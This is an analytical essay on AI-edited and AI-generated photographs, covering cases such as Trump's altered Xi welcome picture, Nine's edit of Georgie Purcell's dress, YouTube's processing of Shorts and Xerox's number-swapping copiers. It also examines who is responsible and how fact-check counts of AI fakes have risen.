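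A picture posted by Trump himself is a more complicated case. He met Xi on the tarmac at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on 23 September 2026, and the next day he posted a picture of the welcome on his social network, Truth Social, with a B-1 bomber passing overhead. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* cited an AFP photograph by Brendan Smialowski in which Trump grimaces as the bomber flies over. Other news agencies had similar shots. In the posted picture, he stands straight and salutes. Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, noted that one of Trump's gloves seemed to have vanished, and that the aircraft, Xi's appearance and parts of the background had also changed. On 28 September, Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, concluded for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the picture had been manipulated with AI.

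There is good evidence that the face of the woman behind Trump was changed, but the identification of the new face as Harp's rests on a resemblance. Madsen reports that the woman was Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, but that her face and clothes look different in the posted version. *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo* (Abravanel, 2026), in the celebrity magazine OK!, describes the 58-year-old Crowley with her hair blowing in her face, and in her place a younger blonde woman whose hair stays perfectly still. Commentators thought the new face resembled Harp, who is 35. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* likewise says the remaining woman "appears to be" Harp, and adds that neither Trump nor the White House had commented.

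The other changes suggest that the woman's new face may have been unintended. An editor who wanted to swap Crowley for Harp had no reason to remove a glove or alter a bomber. A model that regenerates a whole photograph from an instruction can make all these changes at once, so the new face could be a side effect of a request to improve Trump's expression. This is a guess, because nobody has established who altered the picture or how. Either way, no woman who looked like that was standing there.

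The two first ladies, Melania Trump and Peng Liyuan, had joined their husbands at the ceremony, but the posted picture does not show them. The Jerusalem Post says they were either cropped out or obscured. The picture falsely shows the two presidents alone if software replaced the women with tarmac, but not if they were outside the frame or hidden behind another person.

According to Abravanel, the words "Only Trump" and some decorative stars float above the leaders' heads. This makes the picture look more like a poster, and Trump's defenders could argue that it was never meant as a news photograph. Viewers can see that someone added the lettering, but that gives them no reason to doubt the salute or the woman's face, and many supporters probably took the rest for a photograph of the ceremony.

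### Scenes with no original

Fact-checkers could compare Trump's picture with what other cameras had recorded a few metres away, but they can't do this for a wholly invented scene. On 30 November 2026 an X user posted a picture of a US airport security officer in a face-covering veil scanning a passenger, with the words "Irony in a pic." Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) established that the picture came from OpenAI's image tools.

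The best evidence was a SynthID watermark, which OpenAI's own verification tool detected. Hive Moderation put the likelihood of AI generation at 99.2%, though the same detector found nothing in the picture of Trump bowing. Lead Stories also spotted errors in the scene. A sign welcomed passengers to "United States of America" without "the", and the patch on the officer's shoulder was illegible. The setting mixed airport security with entry to the country, which customs officers handle. Such errors help identify fakes for now, but a forger can fix a sign by generating the picture again.

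The post gave no airport, date or name, so no one could find a witness or check a shift roster. Its caption did not call the picture a photograph. The post relied on viewers to assume it was one and to conclude that such things happen at American airports. Someone who already believes they do might object that the picture is less of a fabrication because a similar scene has surely taken place somewhere.

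### A picture that is right by luck

Suppose a colleague who stayed home from a dinner asks an image generator for a picture of twelve people at a restaurant table, with a woman in a green jacket raising her glass. By luck, the image matches how the dinner looked at nine o'clock, down to the creases in her sleeve. He posts it as a photograph of the evening.

Everything the picture shows did happen, so he has faked a photograph but not fabricated an event. His viewers end up with true beliefs, just as someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right minute learns the correct time. The picture would have been the same if the woman had gone home early, so it does not depend on what happened in the way that makes a photograph evidence.

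A match that close would be extremely unlikely. If each of the twelve guests could be smiling or not, and looking left or right, there are nearly 17 million combinations of those two features alone. A match in outline is much more likely, since the model learned from pictures of dinners and most dinners look alike. The reply about the airport picture is therefore weak, because even if a veiled officer has scanned a passenger somewhere, that would support the general statement but not show that the particular scene took place.

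People sometimes defend a false picture because its broader message is true. Full Fact's *Edited photo of Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein circulating again* (2025) describes a picture in which Trump seems to embrace Epstein, the convicted sex offender, under the words "Never met the guy!!!" The original, from 1995, shows Trump with his daughter Ivanka, and someone replaced her face with Epstein's. Real photographs of the two men together exist, so the sarcastic caption correctly implies that they had met. The embrace is still a fabricated event, and anyone who wanted to show that the men knew each other could have used a genuine picture.

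### A composite in which every part is true

At the same dinner, a guest called Sam laughs at a joke. Ten seconds later the director announces that the office will close, and Sam looks stricken. A photographer who captured both moments combines the laughing Sam with the director making the announcement. Both faces are accurate and come from the same room, but the composite shows Sam laughing at the news that his colleagues will lose their jobs, which he never did.

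Chen's argument about quick succession does not justify the picture of Sam, even though the gap was only ten seconds. The argument works for a row of smiling relatives because viewers learn little from how one smile relates to another, but the meaning of this picture depends entirely on how the two faces relate. Brian Walski's composite from Basra and Magnus's hat on Lincoln raise the same problem.

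### Accuracy, origin and the claim

These examples separate three things that usually go together in a photograph: whether its content is accurate, whether it came from the scene, and what someone claims by showing it.

| Picture | Did the happening it shows occur? | Did it come from that scene? | Does someone present it as a photograph of that happening? | Fabricated event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
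| Thirteen guests, labelled as an illustration | No | Partly | No | No |
| Trump at the White House, captioned "Yesterday!" | Yes, on an earlier day | Yes | Yes, with the wrong date | No |
| The generated toast that matches the real one | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sam laughing at the announcement | No | The parts did, but not the combination | Yes | Yes |
| The veiled security officer | No known case | No | Yes, by implication | Yes |

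The argument for judging an image by its accuracy starts with the harm a false one can do. Levy Armstrong would object that she did not cry, whether the tears came from a diffusion model, a paintbrush or an actress. Accuracy also explains why hardly anyone objects to Specht's glacier picture, which gets the important facts right. But viewers can apply this standard only once they know what happened, and people look at photographs of distant events to find that out.

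Knowing a picture's origin helps with this. Someone who learns that a camera recorded the whole picture in one exposure can use it to discover things nobody has told them, such as the grimace on Trump's face. Nobody can use the lucky picture of the toast this way, however accurate it is. But a test based on origin alone doesn't distinguish a labelled illustration from a forgery, and the "Yesterday!" photograph would pass it.

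The Tampa crowd is the best argument for judging an image by the claim made about it. The file was the same in both posts, so neither its accuracy nor its origin can explain why one was a joke and the other a deception. No one accuses novelists and film directors of forgery when they invent events, because they don't claim that the events took place. But the claim can't be the only test, because then a wrong date on a real photograph would be the same offence as an invented officer. The two differ because a sceptic can still examine the real photograph for clues.

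Whether a picture shows a fabricated event therefore depends on accuracy and the claim, while origin determines whether the picture can help anyone find out if the event happened. The Best Take portrait and the picture of Sam have the same kind of origin, so nobody could tell from the editing record alone which was harmless. To tell, a person has to know what the viewer will conclude from each picture and whether that conclusion is true.

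## Whether the tools act without human direction

The photographer who put the laughing Sam beside the director chose both faces. People who publish a false AI-edited picture often say they made no such choice. They argue that because nobody asked for the false element, the tool invented it without direction.

Comparing an edited picture with the original usually shows whether an element is false. It is harder to establish that nobody asked for that element, because often only the user knows what they typed. "Asked for" is also ambiguous. A user who marks an empty area and tells a program to fill it has not named what should appear there, but has chosen the place, started the tool and usually accepted the result. Even if the tool supplied the false element, a person may still have directed the edit.

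### Degrees of direction

The dinner photograph can illustrate four degrees of human direction.

| Degree | Example | What the person chose | What the software supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named content | "Add a woman in a green jacket to the empty chair" | The woman, her jacket and her place | Her face, age and posture |
| Open request | Extending the picture downwards without a description | The area to fill | Everything in that area |
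| Side effect | "Brighten the candle", after which a guest's face also changes | The brighter candle | The brighter candle and the new face |
| Unasked operation | The phone merges faces from several frames on its own | To take a photograph | The merged picture |

Even when a user names the content, an image generator fills in many details. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, asked four image generators for realistic photographs of a man and of a woman in each of 20 jobs. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the word for the person's gender differed. The men were more often doing the job, while the women were more often posing or idle. The generators also added watches and glasses to the men that the prompts hadn't mentioned. No prompt gave an age, but the women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and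 generator.

These generators date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures may not apply to the best current tools. They do show that details the user left open can be set early in the process. About 80% of the difference in layout between the paired pictures appeared within the first 10 to 20% of the steps. When Chakraborty and colleagues used the prompt for a man in the early steps and then switched to the prompt for a woman, three of the four generators produced a woman in only 50 to 81% of pictures.

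### Georgie Purcell's dress

In late January 2024, the Australian television network Nine showed a picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, in a story about duck hunting. Nine's version showed her in a top that exposed her midriff instead of the dress she wore in the original photograph, and she said it also made her breasts larger. She posted the two pictures side by side and wrote that she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP. In a post quoted in B&T's *Any Changes Would Have Required Human Intervention*, she also told Nine that her whole stomach is tattooed.

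Hugh Nailon, the director of 9News Melbourne, apologised. According to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse*, he said the graphics department had found the picture online and resized it, and that during that process "the automation by Photoshop created an image that was not consistent ...". The network said no staff member was behind the alteration.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that changes to the image "would have required human intervention and approval", as AAP's *Nine's sexist AI image of MP labelled a wake-up call* reported. Many people took this as a rebuttal. The New Daily went further than the words it quoted, reporting that Adobe said generative AI features alone could not have made such an edit.

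Nailon was talking about who chose the content, and Adobe about who operated the tool and approved its output, so both statements can be true. Someone at Nine could have enlarged the canvas, clicked a button without typing anything, and accepted a picture with a bare midriff. Cam Wilson made this argument in the news site Crikey, calling Adobe's statement "obviously true" but not a refutation of Nine's. Nine's claim that no staff member was behind the alteration is harder to defend, because its staff resized the picture and put it on air.

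In *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress*, Thomson (2024) explained that Photoshop's "expand" tool, introduced a few months earlier, could add content without a text prompt, and that the result depended heavily on the crop. If the source picture reached Purcell's hips, the tool continued the dress. If it stopped at the neck or the middle of the torso, the tool had much less of the image to work from, and Thomson thought it could plausibly have produced the bare midriff.

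Wilson tried to reproduce the result. He installed a fresh copy of Photoshop with a new Adobe account and collected pictures of Purcell and five party leaders, cropped just below the chest. He then had the program extend each picture downwards, with the prompt left blank, and looked at the first three versions. It put Purcell in bikini briefs or tiny shorts when he used what seemed to be Nine's crop. It gave Pauline Hanson a short dress in one picture and a bare midriff in another, and Jacinta Allan, the premier of Victoria, briefs in one and trousers in another. The three men always got suits, jeans or other full-length trousers.

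Wilson called his test "far from scientific", since he made few attempts and men's formal clothes differ from women's. The test shows that Photoshop could produce this kind of error without a suggestive prompt, which makes Nine's account believable. It can't establish what happened in Nine's graphics department, because Nailon did not name the Photoshop feature or say how the image was cropped.

The crop also matters to Purcell's complaint about her breasts. A reader who knew the software objected under Wilson's article that the expand tool creates new material only in the blank area and along the join, so it could not have enlarged a bust that was already in the picture. The industry website TV Tonight answered a similar objection to its article *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* by saying that it had found the picture Nine started from, and that AI had filled in "midriff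 and more". If the crop was high enough to cut off part of her bust, the expand tool explains all the changes; otherwise, someone must have made a further change.

Photoshop also gave the user three versions to choose from. Suppose that, for a particular crop, 30% of the fills showed a bare midriff. All three versions would show one less than 3% of the time, so an employee who accepted a bare midriff would almost always have passed over an alternative. If the figure were 90%, all three would show one about 73% of the time, and the employee would then have had to run the tool again or go back to the original to avoid it. Wilson's sample is too small to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

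Purcell accepted the apology and said Nine had treated her with compassion. According to The Area News, she added that she was "not sure I buy the AI excuse".

### Elizabeth Laraki's blouse

In October 2024 Elizabeth Laraki, a designer who had worked at Google and Facebook, saw an advertisement for a conference where she was due to speak. In the advertisement, her blouse seemed to be unbuttoned, with a hint of underwear showing. She checked the photograph she had sent the organisers, and the blouse was buttoned. Her shirt pockets were also missing from the advertisement, according to NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024).

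The organisers worked out how it had happened. Mashable India's *‘Edited Photo To Unbutton My Blouse’* (2024) reports that Laraki sent a vertical photograph, which a designer cropped to a square for the conference website. The person who ran the event's social media had only the square version and needed a taller picture. She used an AI tool to expand it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms linked to AI. Laraki wrote that "AI invented the bottom part of the image". The organisers apologised and corrected the advertisement.

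This account is stronger evidence than Nine's, because the organisers traced the steps and Laraki, who had good reason to be angry, accepted their explanation. Nobody seems to have wanted an open blouse, but people decided to crop the photograph, expand the crop and publish the result. If the original had the common three-to-four proportions, the square crop removed a quarter of it, and the tool later generated a replacement for that quarter, although the organisers still had the original photograph on file.

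### Side effects of a requested edit

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, measured how much an instruction without a mask changes the rest of a picture. They ran 1,053 edits from a public test set through Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly available editing model. People had marked the area that each instruction concerned. After one edit, the typical error outside that area was about 63 levels on the scale from 0 to 255 (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 12.1 decibels). When they fed the results back in for further attempts, the error rose to about 82 levels (9.9 decibels).

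These figures exaggerate how much of the scene became false. The model sometimes zooms in slightly, and a shifted picture scores badly even if it shows the same things. The pictures were also only 512 pixels square, smaller than the size that suits the model. On a sample of 160 edits at that larger size, the typical error fell from about 63 levels to 20.

The harm is clearer in edits near faces and text. Jiang and colleagues tested a version that restored the original pixels everywhere outside an automatically drawn mask. When an edit was close to a face or text that was supposed to stay the same, this version still altered the face or text 48% of the time, because the mask can overlap it. They then added separate checks on whether the edit had worked and whether the protected content had survived. If a result failed, the program discarded it and tried again, for example with a smaller mask.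 Unwanted changes fell to 2%, but the program completed the requested edit within those limits only 53% of the time.

*Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) gives an example of the same model changing a woman's appearance although the instruction had nothing to do with her. Such changes can also follow stereotypes. *New Job, New Gender?* (2024) tested older Stable Diffusion models by giving them a portrait and an instruction about what the person should be doing. In some versions, instructions about cooking and knitting made men look more like women, while instructions about fighting made women look more like men.

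In these cases the user did ask for an edit, and may focus on the part they wanted changed. Someone who asks for a brighter candle will check the candle, and could easily miss that the tool also changed the nose of the guest behind it.

### Phones and platforms that edit unasked

Some software starts by itself. The Pixel's generative zoom runs once the user zooms in far enough. Google also automated Best Take, which previously let the user choose each person's face from a series of group photographs. In *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10*, on Google's blog, Thompson (2025) explained that the new version, Auto Best Take, analyses up to 150 frames to find one in which everyone looks right. If it can't find one, the phone makes a composite.

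No person picks the faces in such a composite, but a phone with 150 frames to choose from might rarely need to make one. In the earlier example, all five people looked good in about 8% of frames, so 150 unrelated frames would almost certainly include a good one. However, frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and if one person is looking away throughout, no frame will show all five looking good.

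It isn't clear how often the feature makes composites. In Android Authority's 2026 article *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months, and I'm still confused*, a reviewer described ten months of failed attempts to get one. The reviewer had taken more than 4,000 photographs and videos, and had repeatedly photographed a couple with one of them turning away each time. Switching on a new setting for Auto Best Take didn't help. None of the reviewer's colleagues had seen an automatic composite either, and Google did not answer questions about how to trigger one.

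A few times, a third photograph appeared that the reviewer did not remember taking. The faces in it did not exactly match those in either of the other two. Its provenance data, the file's record of how the picture was made, listed no edits, although pictures made with the manual tool do have an edit listed. It may have been an extra frame, but the reviewer, who was in the photograph and owned the phone, could not tell whether the moment had happened.

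YouTube's processing of Shorts, its short vertical videos, is much better documented. In June 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots as evidence that AI was altering them. The musician Rhett Shull then compared one of his videos on YouTube and Instagram and found that his face had what he called "an oil painting effect" in the YouTube copy. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) also describes warped ears in some cases and sharper wrinkles in clothes. An artist called Mr. Bravo, who runs his videos through an old video recorder to get a 1980s look, complained that the processing had hidden that look.

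In August YouTube confirmed it was running an experiment on some Shorts. Rene Ritchie, who handles its relations with creators, said the experiment used "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise, much as a phone does while recording. A spokesperson, Allison Toh, said the company had not used generative AI. The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) objects that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition, and that software that sharpens pictures can use the same diffusion process as software that generates them. In Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025), the disinformation researcher Samuel Woolley points out that machine learning is a branch of AI.

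YouTube did not describe the technique in enough detail to settle what it should be called. But processing that bends an ear the camera recorded correctly creates a false detail, whatever the technique is called. None of the complaints mentioned an added person or object, so they are evidence of unrequested alteration, not of a fabricated event.

People at YouTube chose the process and decided to apply it, so humans directed the changes, but the videos' creators did not. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, compares this with the airbrushing of photographs in magazines, and notes that neither the creators nor the viewers knew about YouTube's changes. A magazine is publicly responsible for a cover it airbrushes, whereas viewers who noticed Shull's strangely smooth face were likely to blame Shull, who worried that they would think he was using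 AI or cutting corners.

After weeks of criticism, Ritchie said YouTube was building a way to opt out, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. YouTube still reserves the right to enhance videos automatically. According to YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements*, creators can turn this off for future uploads but not for videos they have already posted. Viewers can switch from an artificially increased resolution back to the original.

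### The photocopiers that changed numbers

Even software without AI can replace content that nobody asked it to change. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes errors that the computer scientist David Kriesel noticed in July 2013 in a building plan he had scanned and printed. The copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. Text recognition was switched off, so the machine had changed the picture of the page itself.

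The cause was a method of saving space. The software cut the page into small pieces, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one piece from each group to use in place of the others. Suppose a small digit covers 140 pixels and a 6 differs from an 8 in six of them, so the two match in about 96%. If the program treats anything above 95% as the same character, it may store the 8 and print it wherever there should be a 6. A careful version of the method also stores the differences and corrects the digit, but Xerox's machines apparently left out that step.

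A wrong digit was as sharp as a correct one because it was a real digit from elsewhere on the page, so readers could not spot the error by looking for a smudge. One of Kriesel's machines made the same mistakes every time, while another made different ones on each scan.

Xerox first told Kriesel that it knew about such substitutions in the "normal" compression mode, and advised customers to use the factory setting, "higher". Kriesel then reproduced the fault with that setting too. Xerox confirmed that a bug had been in its software for eight years, and issued a patch that removed the pattern matching. The fault affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

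### Why a missing instruction does not imply intention

No one thinks the photocopiers wanted the rooms to be a different size, but people more readily talk about image generators as if they had intentions. Laraki wrote that the AI "believed" women's shirts should be unbuttoned further. This is harmless as a joke or shorthand, but it suggests that since the conference's employee didn't intend the change, the tool must have.

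A simpler explanation is that the tool reproduced a pattern from its training pictures. One of Wilson's readers suggested that Adobe had trained its model on stock photographs, which tend to show what advertisers like. If so, the model could reproduce the advertisers' preferences without having any of its own. With a different seed, the same photograph and the same blank prompt might have produced a closed blouse.

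The results are not pure accident either. Chance alone would not make women younger in 79 combinations out of 80. People chose to photograph women in certain ways, other people collected those pictures, and developers trained a model on them. None of them had to intend for Purcell to appear on the news with a bare midriff, but a developer who tested the tool on a range of men and women could have found that something like this would happen.

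A label can easily hide the people involved, as in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 820*, which covers Laraki's portrait. A machine classified the harm as unintentional and its main cause as "AI", but the entry also lists an unknown developer and an unknown conference employee who used the tool.

### Who is responsible

Responsibility depends largely on who could have noticed or prevented the false content. Nine had a good chance to do both, since its staff had found the photograph online and could have compared it with the finished graphic in seconds. Wilson argued that Nine's explanation was plausible but still held the network completely to blame for broadcasting the picture. Ed Husic, then Australia's industry and science minister, also said that business "needs to do better". Thomson said that the Australian journalists' code requires accurate pictures, and doubted that an automated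 process would excuse Nine.

The conference employee had less chance of noticing the change because she was working from the square crop, which contained nothing to contradict the open blouse. But she did know that a program had invented the lower part of a real woman's clothing. The organisers had the full photograph and could have compared the advertisement with it, or sent the advertisement to Laraki before publishing.

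The designer of the tool still bears some responsibility for the result, despite Adobe's point about human approval. Approval is a weak safeguard when the person has nothing to compare the result with, or is checking a different part of the picture. The designer decides whether a blank prompt produces plain clothing or whatever is common in the training pictures, and whether the program checks that faces have stayed the same. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that such checks work but make a tool fail more often, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

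When software runs without being asked, whoever set the default bears more of the responsibility. YouTube designed the processing, applied it and published the results, while Shull could not have corrected an edit he didn't know about. A setting changes this only for people who know it exists. YouTube's is a checkbox under the advanced channel settings, available only on a computer. Xerox had warned about character substitution in a manual of about 300 pages, but the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem.

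## The arguments that AI editing is nothing new

YouTube defended its unannounced processing of Shorts by comparing it with what a phone does while recording. People often defend AI editing by likening it to something everyone already accepts, usually Photoshop, though some choose the processing inside every camera.

### The comparison with Photoshop

At its strongest, the comparison supports an argument in four steps:

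1. A skilled person with Photoshop could already make almost any false picture that an AI tool can make.
2. People feared that Photoshop would destroy trust in photographs, but society adapted.
3. AI makes false pictures quicker and easier to produce, which is also what Photoshop did.
4. AI will therefore change little, and society will adapt again.

The claim that people could already fabricate events with Photoshop is largely true. One forger, for example, put Jane Fonda beside John Kerry in a photo. Even critics of the argument that AI editing is nothing new concede some similarity. Jeremy Gray, in PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could*, grants the comparison "some appeal" before rejecting it. The Verge conceded in a podcast introduction that AI editing is in many ways "just a faster, easier version of Photoshop".

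The best-known reply comes from the journalist Jess Weatherbed, in *you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*, which *The Verge* published in August 2024. She imagines someone who wants a photograph to suggest that a person has a drug problem. Doing this by hand requires a computer and an editing program. Photoshop cost $263.88 a year, though free programs exist. The forger then has to find suitable pictures of drug paraphernalia and fit them into the scene.

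Weatherbed's colleague Chris Welch did the same job on a Pixel 9 phone with Reimagine, a Google tool that adds whatever the user describes. He tapped part of a photograph and asked for a "medical syringe filled with red liquid", lines of crumbled chalk, wine and rubber tubing. The tool matched the objects to the camera angle and the texture of the rug. Weatherbed concludes that people never had to inspect every photograph they saw because such edits took skill and time, and that this barrier has gone altogether.

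Rough numbers illustrate her point about scale. If a composite takes two hours and a generated edit takes a minute, someone with ten free hours can make five composites, or make 600 edits and keep only the best. Speed also affects who makes fake images, because a person furious with a colleague may calm down during two hours of masking and shading but probably won't in one minute.

However, making forgery easier matters only where difficulty was holding people back. Anyone who wanted to mislead strangers about a riot could already do so easily by putting a false caption on a real photograph of a different riot. AI helps more when no suitable photograph exists, such as one of a particular colleague beside a syringe. If this reasoning is right, AI fakes should have become more common without replacing false captions.

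Weatherbed's point about unrequested changes, by contrast, doesn't depend on cost. She notes that AI tools sometimes act "with no explicit direction", and cites complaints that they gave women larger breasts and more revealing clothes. The pictures of Georgie Purcell and Elizabeth Laraki support this. An editor using a clone brush would have had to decide to open Laraki's blouse.

### Whether society adapted to Photoshop

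Weatherbed also disputes that people "ended up being fine". In 2003 the British edition of *GQ* made Kate Winslet look thinner on its cover without her knowledge. Its editor, Dylan Jones, said the magazine had altered her appearance "no more than any other cover star". His defence suggests that people adapted partly by getting used to the harm.

PetaPixel's Gray points out that professional penalties also helped society adapt to Photoshop. News organisations dismissed photographers who faked pictures, as the *Los Angeles Times* did with Brian Walski, and the fear of losing a career kept others honest. An anonymous user who posts a generated picture risks, at worst, losing an account. Society's success with Photoshop is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because it depended partly on forgers being identifiable and having jobs to lose.

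Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects to Weatherbed's whole approach. He argues that if the trouble with AI is that it needs no expensive software or training, she is defending the right of rich and well-educated people and companies to manipulate photographs. He adds that people "never should have trusted them in the first place".

It is true that the difficulty of forging photos never stopped the powerful. Stalin employed airbrushers, and *Time* used an artist to alter O.J. Simpson's mugshot for its cover. If the difficulty only keeps out amateurs, it may even help professional forgers, because people who see few fakes are less likely to suspect one. But making forgery available to more people doesn't make up for the harm to the people in the pictures, most of whom are not rich themselves.

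His remark about trust is too sweeping. Magazine covers deserved suspicion long before AI, but a friend's holiday snapshot in 1995 mostly deserved belief, because the friend almost certainly lacked the skill, time and motive to fake it. Faking such a photo now takes less skill and time.

### How common AI fakes have become

Nobody has a representative sample of all the photographs people see, so the best available test of the claim about scale comes from fact-checkers and from users who flag misleading posts. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google, trained 83 people to classify claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023, and the images that went with many of those claims.

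AI-made pictures were a tiny share of altered images until early 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as Photoshop-style edits. The count included each image only once, so the many articles about the fake picture of the Pope in a white puffer jacket did not inflate the rise. Fact-checkers may still have been looking harder for AI that year. Even so, the most common method throughout was to give an image, often an unaltered one, a false context.

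The numbers have since grown considerably. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa found 160 fact checks involving AI worldwide for 2023, 578 for 2025 and 205 for 2026 up to March. In Britain, Full Fact reported four suspected cases in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, but cautioned that this is not a rigorous measurement (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025).

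Raw counts can also grow because fact-checkers publish more, so the share of fact checks that involve AI-generated disinformation is more informative. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects this figure from fact-checking organisations across Europe. Its *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) was followed by *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), which reports another record for December. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) gives the October figures. The share later fell, then rose again in June. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes that rise mainly to a fashion for AI-made videos of football fans. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses software to sort fact checks from around the world, has higher and less steady figures.

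| Who counted | Month | Fact checks or claims | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMO | October 2025 | 1,722 | 12% |
| EDMO | December 2025 | 1,605 | 16% |
| EDMO | June 2026 | 1,361 | 15% |
| ImageWhisperer | April 2026 | 867 | 34% |
| ImageWhisperer | May 2026 | 379 | 25% |

These totals include false statements with no picture, and the AI cases include video and sound. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) has the largest recent count of images alone. It covers posts on X with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. Of 66,135 misleading image posts up to January 2026, 60.2% used real images with misleading captions, 23.3% used edited images and 16.3% used AI-generated ones. A language model did much of the sorting, but its labels matched people's for more than 90% of a sample of images.

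The number of edited images stayed fairly stable while the number of AI images climbed. AI seems to have added new fakes to the old ones, since edited images should have become rarer if forgers had just swapped Photoshop for a faster tool. This counts against the claim that AI changes little.

AI images also attract more attention. Chrysidis and colleagues compared each category's share of the top 1% of posts each month, ranked by likes, reposts and replies, with its share of all flagged posts. The ratio averaged 1.56 for AI images and 0.91 for miscaptioned ones. At that ratio, AI images would make up about 25% of the top posts in a month when they were 16% of all flagged posts.

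### Whether false captions are still the larger problem

Many researchers argue that the fuss about AI distracts from real photographs with false captions. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (September 2026) calls these the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. It bases this on earlier work, not a new count, but the figures from X are consistent with it. Miscaptioned images outnumbered AI images there by almost four to one over the whole period and were still more common at the end.

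The lead has narrowed, though, and newer rankings are easy to misread. ImageWhisperer listed full AI generation as the most common method in both April and May 2026, but it can divide miscaptioned media among several categories. In an undated report on 392 claims, it counted 53 AI-generated images, 66 cases of media out of context and 45 of old media passed off as new. AI images ranked third, but the two categories of real media together had more than twice as many cases.

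All these counts miss any fake that nobody recognises, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that automatic detectors became less accurate as image generators improved. The counts also include pictures that may not involve AI. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 articles in which Full Fact raised the possibility of AI. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of them, and almost certain in another 13.

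Frequency is also a poor measure of harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 cases had little or no potential to cause harm, 24 of them because too few people had believed the claim and 19 because the topic didn't matter. Most of the other 46 could have affected a large part of society, for example by contributing to unrest.

The notes on X partly support the idea that people will adapt. Raters agreed on at least one note for 30.5% of the AI image posts and 28.4% of the miscaptioned ones, so they coped about equally well with both. But they never agreed on a note for about 70% of posts of either kind, and the first note on an AI image typically took 11.7 hours to appear, over two hours longer than for a miscaptioned one.

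In about three years, AI pictures went from rare to routine in fact-checkers' work. Neither side of the argument predicted this very well. AI has changed more than the comparison with Photoshop implies, but the most common way to deceive people with a picture still needs no editing tool.

### The argument that no picture is real

In early 2024 Samsung launched the Galaxy S24, a phone with a tool for erasing and moving objects in photographs. Patrick Chomet, the company's head of customer experience, defended it in TechRadar's *‘There is no such thing as a real picture’*. After recalling the dispute over Samsung's moon pictures, he asked whether a photograph is still real if AI has improved the zoom, the autofocus and the scene, and answered that "there is no real picture, full stop."

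A careful defender could build this argument on Chomet's remark:

1. Every digital photograph is the product of processing that changes or estimates what the sensor recorded.
2. No sharp line separates acceptable processing from the unacceptable kind.
3. No photograph is therefore simply real.
4. A picture edited with AI is therefore no less reliable than any other.

Chomet did not take the last step. He added that people sometimes want to capture a moment and sometimes want to make something new, and that Samsung adds a watermark because customers need to "distinguish between the real and the new". That distinction makes little sense if nothing is real, so his slogan probably overstated a milder view.

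The argument is right that conventional photos are processed too. An ordinary digital camera estimates two thirds of the colour values in its files, so taking a picture with a camera that has no generative AI, as PetaPixel's *There is Such a Thing as a ‘Real’ Photo* proposed, would not disprove Chomet. The article makes a better point when it distinguishes recorded light from "literally synthesizing elements that were never there".

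The argument fails between its third and fourth steps, because an imperfect record can still be informative. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy will still show a five-kilogram gain. A device that printed the average weight for a person of the user's height would show no change. Adjusting white balance is like using the inaccurate scale, while generating a face is like printing the average.

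The lack of a sharp line between conventional and AI editing doesn't make them equivalent. Recorded detail decreases gradually as a phone zooms in, and there is no single magnification at which a number plate stops being evidence. But a plate that fills the frame is still much better evidence than one that covers four pixels.

Much of the argument still holds despite this objection. "Real" and "fake" are poor labels for a whole picture when AI generated one chair and the camera recorded the rest of the room. The statement "I didn't edit it" is also weaker evidence than it used to be, as Pixel owners found when they posted crisp pictures of the lunar eclipse.

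gen-ai.news' *Apparently ‘Photography Is All Fake Anyway’* (2026) summarises a September article about a restaurant that advertised with AI pictures of food. The restaurant's defenders used the same reasoning, pointing out that food stylists use motor oil as syrup and blowtorch raw meat. According to the summary, however, styled food is at least made of materials that exist, while a generator can show a dish no kitchen has produced.

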